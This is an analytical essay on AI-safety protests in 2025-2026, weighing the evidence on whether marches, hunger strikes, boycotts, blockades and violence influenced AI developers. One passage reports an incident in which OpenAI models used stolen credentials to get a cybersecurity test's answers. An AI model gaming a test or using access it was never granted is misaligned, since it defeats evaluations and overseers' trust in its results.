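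A company can also defend its reputation without conceding. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that companies publicised more of their good works, such as charity or environmental projects, after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott got more coverage, and when the company had a better reputation or already publicised its good works often. However, companies with both a high reputation and a long record of such publicity were less likely to respond, perhaps because they felt safe.

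This makes developers' statements about safety hard to interpret. If Anthropic publishes an essay on the dangers of AI a few weeks after a march, the march may have changed the company's plans, its press office may have wanted better headlines, or the essay may already have been in preparation. Silence is just as ambiguous, because McDonnell and King would expect a company with Anthropic's reputation for caution to ignore an attack.

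Boycotts have political effects too. After being boycotted, American companies donate less to election campaigns, and politicians return a larger share of those donations. A developer that lobbies heavily might therefore care about a boycott that barely affects its sales.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Most of the companies in the boycott research made or sold ordinary consumer goods. The study of accountability by Pi and colleagues is more relevant here. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", found 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. From these, they added cases to the study until further ones revealed no new kinds of challenger, response or outcome, and ended with 43.

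One researcher coded every case and wrote a timeline for it. Two others each coded half of the cases and compared their results with the first researcher's. They disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the first researcher had missed some evidence, and resolved the disagreements through discussion and by finding more documents. The method is careful, but it can't show how likely the next campaign is to succeed, because the researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation, and obscure failures seldom leave many records.

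They sorted the responses of companies and public bodies into six kinds. The table gives an example of each and what followed.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said that employers, not its screening software, made hiring decisions | A court rejected the argument, but the case remained unresolved |
| Deny or play down harm | New York police denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company | Journalists found evidence to the contrary |
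| Restrict challenges | Clearview said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson called the British exam-grading system "robust" | The government withdrew it |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho called its formula for disability care budgets a trade secret | The state agreed to replace it in 2017 but had not finished by 2026 |
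| Concede a little and delay | Arkansas gave back pay to people whose care it had cut, but resisted audits | The state eventually abandoned the algorithm |

Many of these defences failed, but the challengers still spent time and money fighting them. The Idaho dispute has lasted fourteen years. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the plaintiffs stopped arguing about how the formula worked and argued that they had never had a fair chance to contest the cuts. That argument won them a settlement, which they then had to make the state carry out.

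Five factors helped determine whether a challenge succeeded. The harm had to be tangible and traceable to someone. A coalition and publicity helped. The organisation weighed what it would lose by giving in, which was less if it had a ready alternative. It also mattered whether a court or regulator could enforce a result. Finally, challengers did better when their framing of the problem connected single incidents to a pattern or gave them a legal right to rely on.

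Strength in one factor could not make up for the lack of another. Writers whose books Anthropic had copied and Europeans whose photographs Clearview had collected both had well-documented complaints and active allies. The writers sued under American copyright law and won a settlement. European regulators fined Clearview, but it largely avoided paying because it had no office or assets in the European Union.

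Four challenges succeeded within the year they began. Stanford University dropped an algorithm that had put few of its junior doctors in line for early Covid vaccines, and the British government dropped its exam algorithm. Two organisations shut down chatbots, one of which served people with eating disorders. In all four cases, people could identify the harm and who was responsible, and the organisation could easily stop using the system.

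The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause had wide publicity and famous signatories, but Pi and colleagues classed its result as minimal or unresolved. The harm at issue lay in the future, so people disputed whether it would happen and who would be to blame. The demand was also broad and threatened the commercial direction of a whole industry. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position might get further by first gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards.

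That advice is sensible for most disputes, but it depends on having time to use the evidence. Campaigners who expect a sudden catastrophe would object that once the harm is tangible, it may be too late to prevent it. They can still follow part of the advice by choosing demands that are easier for a developer to grant.

### Protest from inside Google

Employees have an advantage over marchers because a developer needs them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

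The same tactic failed against Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Staff organised petitions, a boycott and, in 2024, sit-ins, after which Google dismissed about 50 people. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the Nimbus contract, which prevents Google from withdrawing its services. Maven was a small contract close to expiry, so Google could satisfy its staff by letting it expire. Google would have had to break an agreement with a government and lose a good deal of business to satisfy them over Nimbus.

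The victory over Maven was also temporary, since Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in 2025. A company that makes a concession to keep its staff happy can withdraw it once the company worries less about losing them.

### Asking Google DeepMind for a safety report

In June 2025, PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office with a few dozen supporters. They accused Google of breaking a promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a full safety report. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that repeated the complaint.

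This demand was far more modest than a pause. Google could meet it without giving up much, and outsiders could easily check whether it had. When the company released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a description of the model's testing and a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. PauseAI may deserve some credit. But journalists and researchers had made the same complaint in the spring, and Google had since signed a European Union code of practice that requires safety documentation. The code gave Google a reason to publish even without a protest.

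### The hunger strikes

The hunger strikers of September 2025 wanted much more. The San Francisco Standard heard Guido Reichstadter tell another striker that he wanted to see whether there were "10 people of integrity at Anthropic", as Abraham had looked for ten righteous people in Sodom. Anthropic made no known concession during his fast, and five months later it dropped its pause commitment.

Michaël Trazzi ended his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London after fainting, on the advice of two doctors, while a fellow striker, Denys Sheremet, carried on. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express (2026).

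Stop the AI Race cites the answer on its website, and it is the closest thing to a success that the hunger strikers can claim. They had helped make the question familiar, which perhaps made a journalist more likely to ask it. But Hassabis's three-word answer in an interview was not binding, and he did not announce a policy. He might have given the same answer a year earlier if someone had asked.

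Elliot Callender, who is 22, began his fast outside Anthropic in late November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that include an end to training and developing AI, and the use of at least 80% of Anthropic's cash and revenue to lobby for a treaty. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender has eight conditions and would stop if any one of them were met. One is that Anthropic warn users that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic could quickly add such a warning to its website, and it has already told investors something similar.

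Callender would thus end his fast in return for a small concession that Anthropic can make on its own. He told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and he plans to go to OpenAI next. The research on boycotts supports his view that bad press gives him leverage, but a lone faster has to keep reporters interested for weeks. Pho reported that he was on his tenth day on 2 December, so Anthropic had evidently not made such a concession by then.

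### The marches of 2026

Reports differ on how many people joined the marches. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) put attendance on 21 March at "dozens", while Futurism gave the organisers' figure of nearly 200. For 11 July, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported "hundreds" and Financial Express about 400. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* put the September march at "dozens". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists started a group called Irreplaceable in August, and it organised a nationwide walkout in October, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

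| Date in 2026 | Where | Reported size | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Dozens to nearly 200 | A conditional pause |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Hundreds, or about 400 | A conditional pause |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, San Francisco City Hall | Dozens | A pause, a treaty and a local "AI state of emergency" |
| 20 October | OpenAI, with rallies in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
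| 19 November | Anthropic | More than 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement |

Attendance in San Francisco did not grow steadily, even though AI was in the news far more in autumn than in spring. The September march followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's essay on pacing, and took place next to a conference with 43,000 visitors, but it drew fewer people than the July march. The October walkout took place in many more locations, though very few people gathered outside OpenAI. Joining a weekday walkout is harder than joining a Saturday march, so the figures don't prove that support had fallen.

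As of July, none of the companies had directly answered the demand for a conditional pause, Financial Express reported. The Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat* (2026) reported that Stop the AI Race then planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the company met its demands. By September the organisers had widened their aims to include San Francisco's city government and had begun asking staff to leave. This was reasonable, given that their first request had gone unanswered, though the mayor has no power to stop a training run.

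### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

Boycotts let people protest without marching. QuitGPT began in early 2026 by asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political ties. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration banned Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use. QuitGPT's organisers claimed more than a million supporters, but outsiders could not check the number.

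Within days OpenAI amended the contract to add wording against the surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal. Of the protests aimed at AI developers in 2026, this one was followed most quickly by a change in conduct. It also had several of the features the research associates with success. The complaint was about a specific document, the press covered it heavily, customers had an obvious alternative in Claude, and OpenAI could add a clause without giving up the contract.

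Some OpenAI employees also objected to the deal, as did lawyers and former officials who thought the original wording too weak. OpenAI might have made the same amendment to avoid losing researchers, even if no one had cancelled a subscription. The QuitGPT boycott did not get OpenAI to withdraw from military work.

### Voters and data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have a power that other protesters lack, because a town can often refuse permission to build. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

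Earlier disputes help explain the success. Pi and colleagues note that activists have blocked projects in Indiana and Missouri. In Peculiar, Missouri, the developer had required confidentiality agreements that stopped elected representatives from telling residents about the plans. People could see what would happen to their land and water, knew who was responsible, and could stop it through a council or a ballot. The company also had the option of building elsewhere.

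The votes have limited effect on AI safety because developers can build elsewhere. If a developer moves a data centre to the next county, the first county gets what it wanted, but the training run still goes ahead. Refusals in enough places would raise the cost of computing and might slow development a little. But most of the voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and a developer could satisfy many of them with a cleaner, quieter building used to train the same model.

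### Why developers came to back a slowdown

In September 2025, people fasted outside two AI companies to ask for a halt. A year later, after Amodei's essay on pacing, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported some form of coordinated slowdown. Axios observed in July that the cause had passed from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to the co-founders and chief scientists of the leading labs. The activists could naturally think that they had brought about this change.

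The best evidence that protesters influenced the companies is the similarity between what the two proposed. Stop the AI Race had been asking each company to stop if the others did, and the companies ended up saying that they could slow down only together. But people in AI companies had understood for years why stopping alone was unattractive, so they could have reached this position without the protests. People in the industry also influenced the protesters. Trazzi bases his case on what chief executives say about the danger, and PauseAI's recruitment rose after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning. Faster progress in AI could also have alarmed protesters and developers independently, in which case their positions would have shifted together even if neither group influenced the other.

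Anthropic's position had started to shift before the summer. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that the company published on 4 June, argues that AI is already speeding up AI research and might one day design its own successor without people. It cites internal figures showing that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures measure code output rather than progress, but nobody outside Anthropic had them, and a march could not have produced them.

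*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay supported a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms. Anthropic's main objection in February had been to stopping alone, so the change by June was less of a reversal than it looked and mostly one of emphasis. It is hard to say whether the March protest, which drew a few dozen to 200 people on a Saturday, contributed to the change.

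The timing also made some observers suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale only a week before the essay, and they wondered whether the warning about the power of its models was meant to excite investors. Commercial interest could explain why Anthropic published when it did, but it explains less well why OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were behind or level with Anthropic and competing for the same investors, later agreed with it.

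In the Hugging Face incident that followed, OpenAI models, including an unreleased research system, used stolen credentials to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, in addition to the partial pause that Axios reported.

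No protest in 2025 or 2026 produced a comparable change in what a developer did. The incident involved a tangible harm with a known culprit, which the 2023 pause letter had lacked. It was also relevant to OpenAI's earlier pledge to stop at the level its safety policy calls "critical" until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm that they had.

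The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and 17 days after the largest march. By the end of that day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

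The statement differs from the Project Maven protest, in which staff forced their employer to act. The Maven letter opposed Google's management, whereas Amodei signed this statement, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Staff may still have pushed their leaders in private, but in public both groups were asking the government for help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

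The pattern of signatures also counts against the marches as the main cause. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, although the marches in March and July had not gone to Meta. If direct pressure had been decisive, support should have been concentrated in the companies that faced it. Support came from across the industry, as would be expected if the cause was a shock that every researcher read about. Marches can influence people who never see one, so this is evidence about direct pressure only.

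Governments gave developers another reason to want an agreed system. By the time of the statement, the Trump administration's case-by-case restrictions had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and interrupted access to Anthropic's models. Then on 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Amodei's essay appeared eight days later. He was probably working on his proposal already, but developers can ignore protesters more easily than legislators who have passed laws.

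Because some of these causes could have worked together, asking how likely the developers' change of position would have been without each one is less misleading than asking which one was responsible. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of the change is 75% with both the protests and the Hugging Face incident, 60% with the incident but no protests, and 25% with the protests but no incident. In 100 imagined versions of 2026 with both, developers back a slowdown in 75, including 60 in which they would have done so without any protest. The protests therefore made the difference in 15 of the 75 (20%) and, by the same reasoning, the incident did in 50 (67%).

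Someone who thinks the protests mattered more has to argue for a figure below 60%. They could say that years of campaigning had taught reporters, legislators and junior researchers to see the break-in as a warning about loss of control rather than an ordinary security failure. That is plausible, and PauseAI claims to be preparing for this sort of influence. But academics, safety researchers and the companies themselves had spread the same idea to much larger audiences over the same years. A few hundred marchers in San Francisco probably added little to that, and in September Amodei gave the speed of AI research and the break-in as his reasons.

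The subscribers' lawsuit may produce better evidence. If it proceeds, the subscribers' lawyers will want the companies' internal messages about how support for a slowdown developed. Those messages might show whether executives discussed the protesters.

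## Whether disruption and violence help or harm a cause

Marches and hunger strikes have won little from AI developers, and some activists think breaking the law would win more. Whether it would depends on what they do. Marching along the pavement is lawful protest, chaining an office door and sitting in front of it is non-violent lawbreaking, and throwing a firebomb at a house is violence. Property damage is harder to classify because cutting a padlock endangers nobody but arson can kill, and researchers have sometimes studied it together with blockades or assaults.

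### What experiments on disruption have found

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments in which people learned about a protest and then said how much they supported the movement. The researchers varied how extreme the tactics were. For example, an animal rights group either marched peacefully or broke into a laboratory to free the animals. Other experiments used protests against Donald Trump and against abortion, with extreme tactics that included blocking a motorway and vandalising property. In all six, participants gave less support to a movement that used extreme tactics. In five, they also gave less support to its central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

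The researchers attributed the loss of support to weaker identification with the protesters. Participants who thought a tactic was immoral felt less connected to the protesters and stopped seeing them as people like themselves. But the same tactics can put pressure on institutions and attract news coverage, which is the dilemma the paper's title refers to.

Willer and Feinberg later worked with Brent Simpson to study how a group's tactics affect support for its more moderate allies. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate members caused by its more extreme members, and it can be positive or negative. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. The researchers kept the description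 of a moderate group the same and varied the tactics and demands of another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderate group looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Among 1,415 people surveyed before and after, support for Friends of the Earth, an older group that works by lawful means, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, the study had no control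 group. The annual United Nations climate conference also opened the same week, so anyone following the news closely would have heard more about both the protests and the climate.

These results can all be true because the studies measured support for different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked people about the movement that used the extreme tactic, while the other two studies measured support for a moderate group that did not use it. A blockade can therefore reduce support for the blockaders and increase support for their lawful allies.

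A disruptive group helps its lawful allies only if enough onlookers can tell the groups apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blockade raises support for a lawful group by 3 points among people who know it was not involved, and lowers it by 5 points among people who think it was. If *s* is the share who know, the average change in support is 3*s* − 5(1 − *s*) points, which is positive only if *s* is above 62.5%.

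The studies of animal rights and climate protest may overstate what PauseAI would gain from Stop AI's lawbreaking. Few people have heard of PauseAI, Stop AI or Stop the AI Race, and their names are easy to confuse. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had received half a century of publicity by the time Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. Someone who first hears of AI protest through a blockade has no moderate group in mind to compare the blockaders with.

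Violence has a worse record in elections. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, because rain keeps people off the streets but otherwise has little effect on how they vote months later. He found that the violence probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Riots involving thousands of people are a poor guide to the effect of one man with a firebomb. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Simpson's experiments as a justification for violence, since their participants read that the moderate group was separate and were not frightened for their own streets.

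Wasow also found that non-violent protest helped civil rights most when the authorities or vigilantes repressed it. Activists who invite arrest often hope for a similar effect, but Stop AI's members have not faced that kind of repression.

### Stop AI on trial

Before its protest at OpenAI on 22 February 2025, Stop AI announced that at least six people would risk arrest, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*.

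One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She did not want to deny what she had done. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). To support it, the defence served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage in November 2025. Kaufmyn wanted him to give evidence about the danger, and she quoted his remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The court quashed the subpoena in December, and her team said it hoped to issue another.

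California's standard jury instructions set six conditions for the defence, and the defendant must show that each is more likely than not to be true. Kaufmyn's case was stronger on some conditions than on others.

| Condition | How it applied to Kaufmyn |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm | Many AI researchers fear such a harm, but nobody can say when it would come |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | She could have protested on the pavement or lobbied legislators |
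| Her act did not create a greater danger | A chained door can trap people in a fire, but that is a small danger next to extinction |
| She believed the act was necessary | Her willingness to go to jail supports this |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | The blockade took place on a Saturday, at an office rather than a data centre |
| She had not substantially contributed to the emergency | She had no part in OpenAI's work |

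Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence. He argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to give rigorous guarantees of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Testimony like his can help with the first condition but does much less for the fifth, because a jury could agree with him about the danger and still not see how a padlock in San Francisco would reduce it.

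The jury rejected the necessity argument in June 2026 and convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour charges. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so this one doesn't show that the jurors thought the danger was imaginary. American courts have often refused to accept the defence from protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to oppose American spending in El Salvador. It held that necessity cannot excuse breaking a law that isn't itself the target of the protest, since protesters can always turn to Congress. The ruling does not bind California's courts on state crimes, but a prosecutor could make the same argument about a trespass meant to stop superintelligence.

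An English jury was more receptive in 2008, when it acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. The acquittal came after the climate scientist James Hansen testified about the harm from the station's emissions. The activists used a different defence, that they were protecting other property. They also had fewer causal steps to prove, because a coal plant emits carbon dioxide whenever it runs.

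The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and to fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said that the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of the First Amendment, and that she would challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn entered jail on 14 August.

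The case eventually brought Stop AI some attention. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the group's press conference on the day the trial opened, but the Guardian, IBTimes UK and the Indian broadcaster NDTV covered Kaufmyn's jailing. David Krueger, the AI professor who later spoke at the Anthropic rally, said she could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Kaufmyn played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. Parks was protesting against the segregation law she broke, so anyone could see the injustice in her arrest. Because Kaufmyn was not protesting against trespass law, people who heard about her arrest still had to be told why OpenAI's work was dangerous.

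Stop AI has moved towards other targets because of the court order and its own thinking. Kaufmyn said the group had begun to demonstrate at City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI has argued for years, without using blockades, that governments have to do this.

### The arrests of 19 November 2026

Others have taken up the tactic. On 10 August 2026, a few days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Lobbyists work in that office, so the target at least matched the complaint that the company influences the rules.

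More than 100 people rallied lawfully outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Most had left by the time Stop AI unlawfully blocked the front doors to the lobby. Pho reported that police had at least four people in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m., including Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders. Officers then formed a wall in front of the door while other demonstrators kept holding signs and walking around the building. KTVU reported that police arrested the four at the building owner's request and cited them.

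The headlines thus focused on four people rather than on the hundred at the rally. Pho's and KQED's articles both mentioned the arrests in their titles, although both also explained what the rally was about. Without the blockade, the rally might have had smaller headlines about its demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement, or fewer headlines. Comparing it with the lawful marches of 2026 doesn't settle which, because none of them coincided with the largest share sale on record.

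A reader would also have had trouble telling who was responsible for what. Stop AI said in April that it had removed Reichstadter in 2025. But he stood with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall when her trial opened, and Gazetteer SF described him as perhaps the best-known activist currently affiliated with the group. If local reporters can't tell who belongs to Stop AI, most readers will not know that PauseAI would have turned the blockaders away.

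### The threat of November 2025

Callers told police on 21 November 2025 that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people", according to Goldman. OpenAI kept its staff indoors and advised them to remove their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with the company's logo, WIRED reported. Kirchner disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. Kaufmyn asked him on the group's livestream to get in touch.

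No attack followed, and the evidence for the threat is what callers told the police. But the man they named had helped to found Stop AI, so the group could not describe him as a stranger. It could point out that it had expelled him and warned the police once he renounced non-violence, which a group that wanted violence, or did not mind it, would have had no reason to do.

His case is also evidence, though weak, for PauseAI's worry that people who get used to breaking the law may go further than sit-ins. He is only one man, and the rest of the group argued against him. Most people who commit civil disobedience never go further. Kaufmyn, for example, had served short jail terms over several decades of protest on issues including nuclear weapons before she sat down outside OpenAI.

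### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and said they found kerosene, a lighter and incendiary devices on him, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

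California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. Together, these charges could bring a life sentence. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. Some reports mention an unregistered gun, but The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* describes the weapon as a destructive device, which federal law counts as a firearm.

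The public defender for the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home said that the man is autistic, was in a mental health crisis and had committed a "property crime, at best", according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. District attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that he had carried out a "targeted attack". In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the charges have not been proven.

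Officials say the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home carried a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other AI executives. In it he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

His known links to campaign groups are limited to posts on public forums. He joined PauseAI's server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and wrote 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone could read that as a call to violence or as a reason to write to Congress, and before April few moderators would have distinguished between the two readings.

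He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes, according to a Stop AI statement that Goldman quoted. Both groups said he was never a member. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US added that the Discord server was global, open to anyone and separate from the channels her group uses to organise.

Police have considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and it doesn't suggest that a campaign group was involved. A shooting near Altman's home two days after the attack needs similar caution, because police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently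 firing a gun, not of trying to shoot somebody.

PauseAI and Stop AI quickly condemned the attack, as did Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought it made non-violent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do".

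Altman published a photograph of his husband and young child, which he normally would not do, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and that OpenAI, as a major platform, needed to behave more predictably. He also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

The suspect in the April attack used the language of extinction and had read forums full of it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI "panic", told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the November lockdown at OpenAI, and asked how long the people spreading alarm expected to escape responsibility. She accused Elmore of raising the stakes, but not of advocating violence.

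The warnings quite likely shaped his choice of target. A man in crisis who had never heard of AI risk would hardly have travelled from Texas to Altman's gate. It is much harder to know whether, without the warnings, he would have hurt someone else, himself or nobody. Whether the warnings increased the violence or only redirected it depends on that.

The attack's rarity does not settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million Americans have heard that AI could end humanity and that the idea drove one of them to violence. The warning would still have caused an attack, and no speaker could have identified the attacker beforehand. But preventing the attack by silence would have kept the others from hearing about a danger that many experts think is real. Doctors and climate scientists face the same problem when they describe something frightening.

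If warning that AI could be catastrophic makes a speaker responsible for what listeners do, then the developers share the blame. Altman has talked of "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic told investors that AI could pose existential risks. Kaufmyn cited Altman's words as a reason for her blockade. Activists may repeat the warning more often and to more anxious people, but a critic who faults them for this is objecting to their tone and audience rather than to the warning.

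The claims speakers add to the warning that AI might kill everyone probably matter more than the warning itself. A listener who hears only the warning can still vote, lobby or march, but those options seem futile if the speaker adds that catastrophe is a year away and that lawful methods have failed. On the steps of City Hall, an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court, Krueger urged direct, non-violent action but said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Most people think it right to use force against someone who is holding a gun to their head, so the image undermines his advice.

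Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees a different danger in ignoring such people. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He distinguishes groups that want regulation or a pause from those that want to destroy technology by force, and thinks it would be wrong to blame a group for violence merely because it exists. His view is consistent with Sizemore's that protest gives people something else to do. Neither view has been tested on AI protest, and the one relevant episode is ambiguous. Stop AI's rule against talking about violence kept the suspect from discussing it in the group, but it also meant that he went quiet months before the attack, when somebody might still have argued with him or called the police.

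### Whether companies use violence to discredit lawful critics

Elmore said that after the attack people had "really smeared" her group with a connection to it. She had been on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about a firebomb instead. A company under pressure from lawful critics can benefit when people associate them with violence, whether or not it encourages the association.

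Some of what OpenAI's leaders said blurred the distinction between violence and peaceful criticism or protest. Altman's post mentioned an "incendiary article" about him from the week before, probably an unflattering profile in the New Yorker, and a friend's warning that it could make things more dangerous for him. Journalism about a chief executive's conduct is very different from a call to burn down his house. A week after the attack, Chris Lehane of OpenAI criticised "doomers", a word that covers people who plan violence, people who chain doors and people who have never broken a law.

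But Altman also wrote that much of the criticism came from "sincere concern" and was valid, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to discredit critics. Less than four months after the attack, OpenAI moved closer to some of them by endorsing the employees' statement that asked for a way to slow AI down. If the company had hoped to use the violence to make such demands look disreputable, it had dropped that aim by then.

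After Kaufmyn's conviction, Jenkins, the prosecutor, said that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". One of the charges was refusing to disperse at a riot, but the same section of California's penal code also covers anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after a warning. According to the evidence at trial, people sat in front of a door. Blocking an exit is a hazard, so Jenkins had a point about safety, but anyone who read only the charge and her statement could easily have imagined violence.

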